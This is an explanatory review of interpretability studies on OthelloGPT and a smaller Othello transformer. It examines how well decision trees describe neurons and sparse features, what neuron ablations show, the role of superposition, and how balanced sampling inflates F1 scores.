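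A tree that leaves out a condition can still have a high score. Suppose a neuron has a constant activation when five rare conditions all hold and is off otherwise, and that the fifth condition holds in 80% of the positions where the other four do. A tree that tests only those four has perfect recall, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. The matching regression tree has an R² of about 0.8. Both scores are above 0.7, so the neuron would count as explained, but anyone who used the tree's rule as a test for legal moves would be wrong in a fifth of the positions where the four conditions hold.

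The second limit Singh and colleagues mention concerns neurons that depend on continuous quantities. All 320 descriptors are yes/no facts, and a regression tree with 16 leaves can predict at most 16 different activations. If a neuron's activation rises steadily with, say, the number of the opponent's discs in one part of the board, the tree can only approximate the rise with a few steps. A binary tree predicts only whether the activation is above a threshold, so it can't reproduce even those steps.

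### Keeping track of flipped discs

The trees also treat each neuron separately and leave out the attention layers. Singh and colleagues cite Maar's work on how the network tracks flipped discs as an example of computation their method doesn't cover.

A program for Othello would compute the board after each move from the board before it. OthelloGPT has only eight layers, so it can't chain up to 59 such updates. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Maar proposes that the attention layers instead copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves. Most attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves, as Hazineh and colleagues had found, and give less weight to moves further back. They also copy a disc's colour more strongly from a move that flipped it. The result is roughly a weighted average of the disc's past colours, dominated by the most recent flip.

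In one of Maar's examples, the network had the wrong colour for the disc on D3 before the attention layer in layer 1. The disc had flipped three moves earlier, and the attention layer used that flip to correct the colour. To test this more widely, Maar kept only the information about colours and flips, plus an average background, and compared the attention layers' output with the original. Over 64,000 games, the two agreed on a disc's colour 81.8% of the time, or 76.8% with only the information about flips. Maar therefore calls the account a rough approximation. A tree for an MLP neuron can't describe this process, because it takes place in attention and depends on a weighted history instead of a few facts about the current board.

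Maar also tested whether single neurons compute which discs the latest move flips. The weights of one neuron, L1N1411, suggest that it fires when a disc on H7, G6 or F5 flips a diagonal line ending at C2. Maar then defined a rule for every end square, direction and number of flipped discs, and matched neurons to rules by their average activations over 10,000 games. For each move, he kept the activations of the neurons matched to the rules that applied and set every other neuron in the layer to its average. If the matched neurons compute the flips, the network should still have flipped the right discs. In most layers, it did no better than when he set all the neurons to their averages. It did better only in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that a large share of the layer was left unchanged.

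This is a negative result for one specific set of rules, and Maar calls it only mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. He had checked just one example thoroughly and says his code may contain a bug. Singh and colleagues go further, citing him as having identified "flip" circuits that are explicitly not based on rules. But he gave only an approximate account of how colours carry over between moves, and his attempt to explain the flips themselves failed.

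The failure could also have occurred even if many neurons follow rules. L1N421 supplied only 37% of the change to C4, and neurons with related rules supplied much of the rest. If flips generally depend on several overlapping neurons, keeping only those that match one exact rule could remove too much of the signal, even when a small tree could predict every neuron involved.

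## Removing and replacing neurons in OthelloGPT

A regression tree with a high R² predicts a neuron's activation well, but the network's moves may not depend on the part of the activation that the tree predicts. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced well-described neurons with the output of their trees and, in a separate intervention, removed the neurons whose rules match a particular line on the board.

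### Replacing neurons with their trees

In the first test, Singh and colleagues went through the network layer by layer and replaced the activations of well-described neurons with the predictions of their regression trees. These trees output a number, so nobody has to choose a value for "fires", as Palumbo and colleagues did for the 2-SAT solver. As baselines, they set the neurons to zero or to their average activations. They compared the accuracy of the predicted moves and the KL divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities move from the original ones:

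KL = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the original probability of move i and q_i is its probability after the change. The result is 0 if all the probabilities stay the same.

If a neuron's activation has mean μ and variance σ², replacing it with the tree's prediction gives a mean squared error of (1 − R²)σ², compared with σ² for replacing it with its mean and σ² + μ² for replacing it with zero. At an R² of 0.7, the tree's error is 30% of the error from using the mean. The tree is therefore guaranteed to have a smaller error on individual neurons, but the test is useful because it measures the effect on the model's output, where the errors of many neurons combine.

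The trees' errors partly cancel if they are unrelated, but they can all push the network in one direction if many trees miss the same fact. The move number may be such a fact, since no descriptor records it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin et al., 2024) reports neurons that depend more on the move number than on which moves the players made.

Replacing a neuron's activation with zero is riskier than replacing it with its average. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 neurons to zero in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing the same activations with their values from other questions had almost no effect, because they hardly varied between questions. Zeroing had removed a constant that the model relied on, and there was no sign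 that it had removed information about any particular capital.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such interventions on a common scale. Applied to OthelloGPT, suppose a neuron's activation is a when a pattern is present and a′ when it is absent. Setting the neuron to v then has the dose

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 keeps the neuron's activation at its value with the pattern present, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value without the pattern. If the neuron outputs 3 with the pattern and 0 without it, zeroing the neuron is a dose of −1. If it outputs 2.6 and 2.4, zeroing is a dose of −25, which moves the activation 13 times as far as removing the pattern would.

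The two baselines nearly agree for a neuron that is usually off. If the first neuron fires on 5% of positions, its average is 0.15, and setting it to that average gives a dose of −0.9. A large gap between the baselines would suggest that some neurons supply a constant.

### Removing the neurons for one line

The second test uses the fact that a move can be legal for different reasons. For example, C0 may be legal because of the diagonal C0, D1, E2 or because of the row C0, C1, C2. Singh and colleagues chose two three-square patterns that can make the same move legal and zeroed the neurons whose rules match one of them. They then compared positions where the matched pattern holds with positions where the other pattern, the control, makes the move legal.

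If the neurons detect only the matched pattern, removing them should lower the move's probability in the first set of positions but not in the second. If they promote the move regardless of why it is legal, its probability should fall equally in both sets. Removing the neurons would also remove any constant like the one Yavuz found, but it would do so in both sets, so the constant couldn't easily explain a difference between them.

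One of the two patterns was a diagonal pointing to the middle of the board, and the other was part of a row or column. Both were equally far from the four central squares, counting steps along rows and columns. Matching the distance matters because play spreads out from the centre, so closer patterns tend to appear earlier in the game. Singh and colleagues also randomised which pattern served as the control. Otherwise, a general difference between diagonals and rows or columns could look like an effect of the rule.

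| Measure | Squares | Matched pattern | Control pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | All 60 | 0.057 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Share of cases where the probability falls below 1% of its original value | All 60 | 0.058 | 0.015 | 3.9 |
| The same share | Central squares excluded | 0.077 | 0.0076 | 10.1 |

The abstract reports a "5-10 fold stronger degradation" for the matched patterns, but only the last row comes close to that range. Over all 60 squares, the ratio is 3.9 for near-total losses and 1.8 for the average fall, so the abstract's figure depends on both the measure and the choice of squares.

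The control drop is more than half as large as the matched drop, so much of the average effect isn't specific to the matched pattern. This may be because some neurons respond to any of several patterns that make the same move legal. Lin and colleagues found 610 such neurons, with an F1 above 0.99 across 60,000 positions. A search for neurons that detect a diagonal would find one with the rule "this diagonal or that row", but removing it also weakens the model's prediction of the move when only the row is present.

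Near-total losses of probability separate the two conditions better because they occur only when a move loses almost all its support. When the control pattern holds, neurons that detect only that pattern keep working, so the move usually keeps some of its probability.

Excluding the central squares raises the share for the matched pattern and roughly halves it for the control, so the central squares must have weaker matched effects and stronger control effects than the rest. One possible reason is that lines can reach a square near the centre from all eight directions, but a corner from only three. A neuron for a central square may therefore cover more kinds of line, and several lines may make the move legal at once.

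Each legal move starts with only a share of the total probability, so the average fall of 0.057 can be a large relative loss. With eight equally likely legal moves, each would start at 0.125, and the fall would be 46% of that. The 5.8% of cases with near-total losses could then contribute at most about 0.007 to the average, so most of the fall would come from partial losses in many positions.

### Why accuracy stays above 99%

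Legal-move accuracy stayed above 99% even after these losses. Singh and colleagues count a prediction as accurate if the move is still among the network's top N, where N is the number of legal moves in the position. The network gives each legal move a probability of about 1/N and illegal moves almost none, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above the illegal ones.

In one example, removing the neurons lowered the logit for D1 from 8.56 to 4.05. That was still above the illegal moves, which were at about 2.19, so this counts as accurate. If the position had eight legal moves that all started at 8.56, the probability of D1 would have fallen from 12.5% to 0.16%. That is 1.3% of its original value, so it wouldn't count as a near-total loss. The KL divergence would rise from 0 to 0.43.

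In a second example, D1 ended at 2.60 and the illegal moves at about 2.26. The network then gave D1 only 1.4 times the probability of an illegal move, but the prediction still counts as accurate. Only the third example counts as wrong, because D1 fell to 1.61, below some illegal moves and out of the top eight.

Checking only whether the network's first choice is legal is even less sensitive, because the check still passes if a different legal move becomes the first choice. Maar removed most of the input to the last MLP layer, keeping only the network's state after layer 0 and the output of the last attention layer. The share of illegal first choices rose almost ninefold, from 0.007% to 0.061%, but accuracy was still above 99.9%. The F1 of the move predictions fell more, from 0.993 to 0.961.

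### Why so much survives

The differences between matched and control patterns are good evidence that the rules pick out neurons with specific effects. But near-total losses are rare even for matched patterns, so the network usually has other ways to detect legal moves.

Some of the remaining support may come from neurons that the search missed. For example, a neuron that responds to the right line may have a rule too long for a tree of depth four, so it would keep working after the others were removed. Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that some lines have no dedicated neuron. The neurons they found in layers 4 to 6 that detect patterns for a single move covered 75.2% of all patterns with an F1 above 0.99, or 90.6% with an F1 above 0.9.

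A group of neurons can also have a strong effect that another group could produce. In a second experiment, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from one question into another to change a language model's answer. At least two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.

Suppression may also hide part of the effect. Lin and colleagues removed pattern neurons and measured the probability of the move that their patterns make legal. Removing neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered this probability by an average of 1.5%, compared with a change of 0.03% for other squares. Removing neurons in layer 7 raised it by an average of 15%. The researchers suggest that the layer-7 neurons suppress legal moves to keep the probabilities even.

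If these neurons respond to the signal from earlier pattern neurons, removing those earlier neurons would also weaken the suppression, and the move would lose less probability than expected. Ahmad and colleagues found this kind of response in four language models. Of 81 units that the removed signal could reach, 68 responded reliably to its strength, and 52 of those counteracted it. They argue that these units already opposed the signal before the intervention, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. Nobody has shown that layer 7 of OthelloGPT works this way, but if it does, the ablations understate how much the earlier neurons contribute.

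Removing neurons tests whether the network needs them, not whether they are enough on their own. Maar tested whether they are enough for flipped discs by keeping only the neurons that matched his rules, and this mostly failed. A similar test for legal moves could keep the neurons that match a line and set the other neurons in their layer to their average activations.

### When a neuron fires and what it does next

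Lin and colleagues' layer-7 result also shows a basic limit of the trees, which describe when a neuron fires but not its effect on the output. A neuron in layer 5 and one in layer 7 could fire in the same positions, and so have the same tree, even if one promotes a move and the other suppresses it.

For example, of the four neurons whose trees best predict that the disc on G2 has just flipped, only two add "G2 is theirs" to the network's record. Singh and colleagues also ranked neurons by how strongly each one adds "G2 is theirs" when the disc flips.

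The two rankings can differ because ranking by F1 favours neurons that fire only when G2 flips, regardless of their output. A neuron that also fires for other flips could contribute just as much to "G2 is theirs" but rank much lower by F1.

Oikarinen and colleagues express the distinction by splitting the network at the neuron. In simplified notation, the network's output is

f(x) = g(a(x), r(x))

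where a(x) is the neuron's activation on input x, r(x) is the activations of the other neurons in its layer, and g is the rest of the network. An input-based explanation approximates a(x), as a tree does. An output-based explanation approximates how g(z, r(x)) changes as someone sets the neuron to different values z. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the two equally important and note that they may need different explanations.

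The second function still depends on r(x), so the same activation can have different effects in different positions. Suppose a neuron raises the logit for C0 by 1 in a position with eight legal moves, each with a logit of 8.56. If C0 is illegal and has a logit of 2.19, its probability rises from 0.02% to 0.06%. If C0 is one of the eight legal moves, its probability rises from 12.5% to 28%.

The same gap appears in language models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a unit that activates on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. The two descriptions together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

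They also compared input-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 sparse features, which are units of an auxiliary network trained to re-express a layer's activity with few units active at once. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output-based one was more general, and for another 23, the two covered different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13, they had no clear relation, even though both had passed their own tests. Descriptions that combined both kinds usually did best at predicting both what activates a unit and how it changes the output.

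## Trees for sparse features in a smaller Othello model

A neuron's tree can be large because the neuron responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a neuron in an Othello network fires when either of two non-overlapping lines of three squares is complete. A tree for one line needs four leaves. A tree that checks one line and then the other needs 13, because it repeats the second line's tests in three places. If researchers could replace the neuron with two units, one per line, they would have two small trees to read instead of one large one.

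Zhang (2026) applied this method to a network trained on a 6 × 6 board, fitting trees to sparse features instead of raw neurons. The work, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, is a master's thesis in statistics at the University of California, Los Angeles.

### Why a neuron may respond to several things

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in small networks that had to compress five properties into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five as directions in a plane, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

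These directions are 72° apart, so they interfere. If one property is present with strength 1, the reading along a neighbouring direction is cos 72° = 0.31, and a cut-off of 0.5 removes this false signal. But if two properties that aren't neighbours are present together, their readings each fall to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the reading for the absent property between them is 0.62. Superposition therefore works well only when few properties are present at once.

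Each of the two numbers also responds to several properties. If one property lies along the first axis, the first number is 1 for that property and 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated properties in this way.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that some neurons must be polysemantic when there are more properties than neurons, because the properties can't each have their own neuron. This argument may not apply to Othello. On a 6 × 6 board, 316 lines can make a move legal, and Zhang's network has 512 neurons in each MLP layer. One layer could give every line its own neuron, although the network also has to keep track of colours, flips and earlier moves.

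### From neurons to sparse features

A sparse autoencoder, one kind of auxiliary network that produces sparse features, tries to undo superposition by re-expressing a layer's activity, x, with many more units than the layer has:

h = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vh + c

Each number in h is the activation of one sparse feature, and the matching column of V is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. W, b and c are also learned, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. Training usually brings x̂ close to x while penalising active features. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) applied such autoencoders to networks for chess and Othello.

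A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so that it can replace the layer. An autoencoder feature describes information present at some point in the network, while a transcoder feature describes a step in the MLP's computation. In a blind comparison on a language model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

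Zhang uses the JumpReLU activation function, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced into sparse autoencoders:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here z is a feature's total before the activation function, and training sets a separate threshold θ for each feature. Suppose z is about 3 when some property is present and between −1 and 0.4 when it is absent. ReLU would leave many weak false activations. Subtracting 0.4 from every total first would remove them but also shrink the value of 3 to 2.6. JumpReLU with θ = 0.4 removes them and leaves the 3 unchanged.

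This also supplies the threshold that a decision tree needs. A feature's activation is either exactly zero or above θ, so the feature fires whenever its activation isn't zero, and nobody has to choose a cut-off such as 0.5 or a tenth of the maximum afterwards. Training settings can still affect θ. For example, a stronger penalty on active features would normally raise it. In Zhang's case, changing the strength of the penalty made almost no difference, because the optimiser's rescaling cancelled the change.

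The number of active features can vary with the input, from about 15 in simple positions to about 40 in complicated ones. Zhang first tried a method that always keeps the same number active, but it made the features much harder to interpret. In simple positions, it kept some features active even though they carried little information.

### The network and its trees

Zhang's network has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and uses 128 numbers to represent each position in the move list. It learned from random games. About 5.7 million were generated, averaging 32 moves each. When there are k legal moves, on average 99.62% of the network's top k predictions are legal.

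For each layer, Zhang trained a transcoder and an autoencoder with 8,192 features each. Most features never fire. In the layer 0 transcoder, only 543 do, and about 14 fire on an average input.

All twelve replacements kept accuracy within 0.33 percentage points of the original. Zhang concludes that features without a clear rule must reflect the network's own representations, not poor training. But the training rewarded correct predictions of the next move, not a close copy of the MLP's output, so a transcoder could reach the same accuracy with a different computation. Next-move accuracy is also a lenient test, as Singh and colleagues showed by removing neurons from OthelloGPT.

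The trees can test about 700 descriptors. These cover the contents of each square, the discs that just flipped and in which directions, the last six moves, and which squares the players have used so far. They also include the number of discs, the number of legal moves, and the state of the corners and edges.

For each feature, Zhang tried trees up to depth 10 and kept the shallowest one with an F1 of at least 0.99 on validation data. If none reached 0.99, Zhang kept the tree with the highest F1. This fallback can make a feature look more complicated than it is. If a tree of depth 2 scores 0.951 and one of depth 9 scores 0.953, the fallback selects the deeper tree for a gain of 0.002.

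### Results by layer

| Layer | Transcoder features tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | Autoencoder features tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 617 | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 714 | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 663 | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 351 | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 460 | 10.2% | 59.1% |
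| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43.3% |

The share of features with an F1 above 0.99 falls with each layer for both transcoders and autoencoders. With a cut-off of 0.90, the transcoder share falls until layer 3 and then rises, while the autoencoder share is highest in the middle layers.

Although the percentages fall, the number of features above 0.99 is higher in layer 5 (280) than in layer 0 (221), because the layer 5 autoencoder has a much larger set of features. Some features also share a rule, so the 617 autoencoder features tested in layer 0 have only 312 distinct rules.

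The 58.1% figure for the layer 0 transcoder leaves out 285 of its 543 active features, because Zhang fitted trees only to features with at least three firing and three non-firing examples. The 150 features above 0.99 are 28% of all 543. The decline would still be steep, since the same calculation gives 1.7% for layer 5.

A feature with an accurate tree may have little effect on the network's accuracy. Zhang removed the least active features from each transcoder to find how few were needed to keep accuracy at about 99.5%. Layer 0 needed 291 features, including all 150 with an F1 above 0.99. Layer 5 needed 800, including only two of its 53 features with an F1 above 0.99. The other 51 may still matter in the few positions where they fire, since removing them would barely change an average over all positions.

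### Simple features and deep trees

One autoencoder feature in layer 3 fires until someone plays on square 27, counting row by row from 0. Its tree has one test, two leaves and an F1 of 1.000. Discs stay on the board in Othello, and square 27 starts empty, so "not yet played" means the same as "empty" and the feature records an ordinary fact about the board. Similar features appear in layers 0 to 2, so the network may just be carrying this kind of information forward.

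Late features rarely have such short rules. In layer 4, 74% of the transcoder features that Zhang counts as interpretable need a tree of depth 5 to 10. In layer 5, 2,079 features have an F1 above 0.90, but Zhang says most of these fits come from deep, complex trees that people can't really understand. A tree of depth 10 can have up to 1,024 leaves, so a feature can have a high F1 without a readable explanation.

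Some of these trees may still have a short description. Suppose a feature fires when a move on an empty square is legal along any of four lines, each with one disc to flip. The formula joins one fact about the empty square by AND to an OR of four pairs of facts. A tree that checks the lines one after another needs 32 leaves and a depth of 9. With a fifth line, it would need a depth of 11, beyond Zhang's limit.

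If those were the only lines that could make the move legal, a single descriptor for "this move is legal" would reduce the tree to two leaves. Zhang's descriptors include the number of legal moves and how they are spread over the board, but Zhang doesn't mention one for the legality of each possible move. Zhang concludes from a comparison with random forests that missing descriptors are a bigger problem than the simplicity of a single tree.

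### Changing features during a game

Zhang also changed the activations of selected features while the network was predicting moves. Setting a sparse feature to zero is less disruptive than zeroing a raw neuron, because the feature is already zero whenever it isn't firing. Zeroing a raw neuron can remove a constant that the network relies on, as Yavuz found in a language model.

In one experiment, a player had just moved on square 32. One transcoder feature in layer 0 detects moves on square 32 and another detects moves on square 18, each with an F1 of 1.000. Zhang swapped their activations, so the network received the signal for a move on 18. The total probability of the two moves that are legal only after a move on 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. The probability of the move that is legal only after a move on 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

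In another experiment, Zhang set to zero nine transcoder features in layer 4 whose rules all involved the opponent's disc on square 8. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, while changing an unrelated feature left it at 0.02%. But the probability of the moves that depended on the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, so the network must still have had some record of the disc. The same intervention in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect.

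All six of Zhang's interventions use a single 32-move game, and most involve features with very simple rules. They are good evidence that those features affect the network's moves in that game, but they provide little evidence about the thousands of late features with deep trees. Zhang also never replaced a feature with its tree's prediction, so the trees' substitution fidelity is unknown.

### Did superposition limit the raw neurons?

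Zhang argues that superposition limited Singh and colleagues' trees to an R² of about 0.8, and that using sparse features instead raised F1 above 0.99. The superposition explanation is Zhang's interpretation. Singh and colleagues mention several possible limits, such as rules that need more than four tests.

The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of superposition:

| | Singh and colleagues | Zhang |
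|---|---|---|
| Board | 8 × 8 | 6 × 6 |
| Layers in the network | 8 | 6 |
| What the trees predict | Raw neurons | Sparse features |
| Descriptors | 320 | About 700 |
| Largest depth in the main analysis | 4 | 10 |
| Main score | R² | F1, with balanced samples |

Extra descriptors and deeper trees could raise the scores even if the neurons weren't polysemantic. F1 and R² also measure different things. For example, one of Zhang's layer 1 features fires near the end of the game, when there are at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves. Its tree has an F1 of 0.959. In one game, the feature's activation rose from 0.9 at move 27 to 11.0 at move 32. This increase doesn't affect F1, but a tree that didn't predict it would have a lower R².

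An F1 above 0.99 is also unusual among the sparse features. Over all six layers, 7% of the transcoder features and 14% of the autoencoder features that Zhang tested reached it. A fairer comparison, which the thesis doesn't include, would fit trees to the raw neurons of the same 6 × 6 network, with the same descriptors, depth limit and score.

Recent work on language models makes the superposition explanation less certain. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that raw MLP neurons could describe a model's behaviour as sparsely as autoencoder features. In a test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control what the model did.

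Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron. In late layers, these features account for about half of all feature activations. The other features varied more when the researchers retrained the transcoder, so some of them may reflect the transcoder more than the original network.

They also found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, while its weaker activations are more mixed. The threshold could therefore explain part of the difference between the Othello studies. Some of the same neurons might follow shorter rules if the threshold were higher than the one Singh and colleagues used.

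### Why the best fits are in different layers

The best fits for raw neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6 of OthelloGPT's eight layers, while those for sparse features are most common in layer 0. Different cut-offs may explain part of this contrast. Singh and colleagues counted trees with an R² above 0.7, which leaves room for many errors, while Zhang's clearest trend appears with a cut-off of F1 above 0.99. At an F1 cut-off of 0.90, layer 5 has a larger share of well-predicted transcoder features than layers 2, 3 or 4.

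Early neurons may also be more polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest this as one possible reason why few transcoder features match single neurons in the early layers of language models. If the same is true of Othello networks, sparse features would make the biggest difference in early layers. But this wouldn't explain why so few sparse features have nearly exact rules in the last layer.

The smaller network may have to do more computation in that layer. In OthelloGPT, the record of the board is nearly complete by the end of layer 4, which leaves three layers for finding legal moves and setting their probabilities. Linear probes for the board in Zhang's network also reach their highest accuracy, 98.0%, in layer 4, but only one layer follows.

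Zhang's layer 5 may therefore be more like the last layer of OthelloGPT than like its layers 5 and 6. Singh and colleagues excluded that layer from their replacement test because it seems to clean up the final output and doesn't follow simple rules.

Alternatively, the transcoder may not separate the last layer's computation well. On an average input, 228 of its features fire in layer 5, compared with 10 to 30 in the earlier layers. If it spreads one rule over many features, there may be no single feature that follows the rule exactly. Finding that raw neurons in that layer have shorter rules than the sparse features would support this explanation.

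## Why a larger tree may not score higher

Extra leaves barely helped the trees for the 2-SAT solver, and many of Zhang's trees for sparse features stay below an F1 of 0.9 even at depth 10. A score that stays low as the tree grows could mean that the algorithm hasn't found the right tree, that the descriptors leave out something the unit responds to, or that the unit's behaviour is partly noise. Each problem needs a different remedy. Zhang tried to identify the cause by fitting random forests to the same features.

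### One tree against a hundred

A random forest is a collection of decision trees. To make the trees differ, the algorithm fits each one to a random resample of the training inputs and usually lets each split choose from only a random subset of the descriptors. It then combines the trees' predictions, for example by majority vote, which cancels many of the errors that single trees make by accident. If three trees were each wrong on 20% of inputs and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on 10.4%. Real trees share many of their errors, so the gain is usually smaller.

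A forest of a hundred deep trees is too large to read as an explanation, but it is a useful reference for judging a single tree. If the forest predicts a feature well and the single tree doesn't, the descriptors contain enough information and the single tree doesn't use it. If the forest also predicts the feature poorly, the descriptors probably lack the concept.

Zhang's forests had 100 trees each, with the same maximum depth of 10 and the same descriptors as the single trees. Zhang then sorted the features by which method had an F1 above 0.9:

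| Category | Tree above 0.9 | Forest above 0.9 | Transcoder features | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes | Yes | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Complex but Explainable | No | Yes | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Feature Insufficient | No | No | 13.1% | 20.0% |
| DT Superior (decision tree only) | Yes | No | 2.7% | 2.0% |

Zhang concludes that the main bottleneck is the list of descriptors, not the use of a single tree. The autoencoder results support this, since "Feature Insufficient" is more than twice as common as "Complex but Explainable", but the two categories are almost equally common for the transcoders.

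The label "Simple" is also broad, since it includes trees too large for people to read. And the 70% figures don't match Zhang's main results, which use the same maximum depth. In those results, a single tree has an F1 above 0.9 for 67% of the transcoder features and 50% of the autoencoder features, compared with 74% and 72% here. Zhang doesn't explain the difference. If it comes from drawing different samples, all of these shares are less certain than they look.

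### Five features checked by hand

Zhang also inspected five transcoder features from layer 4 and described them as one from each category, but none is "Simple" and two categories appear twice.

| Feature | Tree F1 | Forest F1 | Firing examples | Category | Zhang's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N8007 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 50 | Complex | An AND of four or more descriptors |
| N6482 | 0.759 | 0.933 | 158 | Complex | A complex spatial pattern |
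| N6674 | 0.818 | 0.863 | 1,000 | Insufficient | The forest helps only slightly |
| N4431 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 30 | DT Superior | The forest overfits |
| N7706 | 0.923 | 0.833 | 71 | DT Superior | A simple rule |

N8007 shows why a forest's success doesn't prove that a single tree is too limited. An AND of four descriptors needs only five leaves, and even an AND of ten would fit within Zhang's depth limit. The greedy algorithm more likely picked a wrong test somewhere, which can easily happen with 50 firing examples and about 700 descriptors. The forest averages out such mistakes. With more data or a better search, a small tree might have done just as well.

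For N4431, the difference between the tree and the forest depends on very few inputs. The neuron has at most 30 firing examples, so an F1 of 0.929 means either 13 correct "fires" predictions and two errors, or 26 and four. That is too little evidence to say that either method is better. N6674 is the most convincing case of the five because both methods fail on it even though it has 1,000 firing examples.

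### When both methods fail

A tree and a forest might both fail even when no descriptor is missing, because they choose splits in the same greedy way and so can miss the same rules. In an exclusive-or of two descriptors, neither is informative until the tree has split on the other. According to *Uncovering Feature Interdependencies in High-Noise Environments with Stepwise Lookahead Decision Forests* (2020), a forest sometimes finds the rule anyway, but probably won't if other descriptors have even slight predictive value, because its trees split on those instead. In the benchmark of *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023), forests largely outperformed the other methods on four of five datasets but did comparatively badly on the one built from an exclusive-or, even though three splits would have been enough to separate its classes.

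*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) proves when this happens for descriptors that are independent and true half the time. With true coded as +1 and false as −1, the rule can be written as a sum of products of descriptors. Greedy growth needs exponentially more examples as the number of descriptors rises, unless the products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new descriptor. An AND of A and B equals (1 + A + B + AB)/4, which meets this condition because A and B appear separately before AB. Exclusive-or is just the product AB with its sign reversed, so it introduces two descriptors at once. The same lower bound applies to forests. Searching directly for the best tree would need far fewer examples but much more computation.

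In Othello, a disc's colour and the player to move combine in this way to determine whether the disc is "mine". If the descriptors gave only colours and turns, a tree and a forest could both miss "mine", even though those descriptors determine it. Zhang avoids this by including "mine" and "theirs" as descriptors. Rules about lines of discs are less of a problem, because an AND or OR in which each descriptor always counts in the same direction meets Tan and colleagues' condition.

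A program can check directly for missed pairs. *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (2025) counts only 8,000 possible trees of depth two for 20 yes/no descriptors. For 700 descriptors there are 343 million, but the program doesn't have to try them all. For each possible first test, it can find the best second test on each side separately, which takes about 980,000 comparisons in total.

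The depth limit could also make both methods fail, since it applies to every tree in the forest. Averaging lets a forest approximate some longer rules, but the forest still may not score above 0.9.

Noise near the firing threshold has the same effect. Suppose a listed fact holds in half of all positions, and a feature fires in 70% of those and never otherwise. In the other 30%, many weak influences leave its total just below the threshold. On a sample with equal numbers of firing and non-firing examples, the rule "fires if the fact holds" has perfect recall but an F1 of 0.897. If no other listed fact helps, Zhang's method would label this feature "Feature Insufficient", although the main fact it responds to is on the list.

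### How balanced samples raise F1

F1 also depends on how many non-firing examples the test contains. If a tree has recall r and predicts "fires" on a share f of non-firing inputs, and the feature fires on a share p of all inputs, then

F1 = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this formula to a tree with 99% recall and 1% false alarms.

| Share of test inputs on which the feature fires | Precision | F1 |
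|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced sample) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 7.2% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The tree is equally good at recognising firing and non-firing inputs in every row. But when the feature fires on 1% of inputs, there are 99 non-firing inputs for each firing one, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces as many false alarms as correct predictions of firing.

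Zhang balanced the firing and non-firing examples before fitting the trees, but doesn't say whether the validation examples were balanced too. They probably were, since the thesis describes only one way of sampling. The features fire much less than half the time. Dividing the average number of active features by the number that ever fire gives average rates of 1.3% to 7.2% for the transcoders, depending on the layer, and 3.1% to 5.0% for the autoencoders. Some features fire for most of a game, which raises these averages, so a typical feature probably fires less often.

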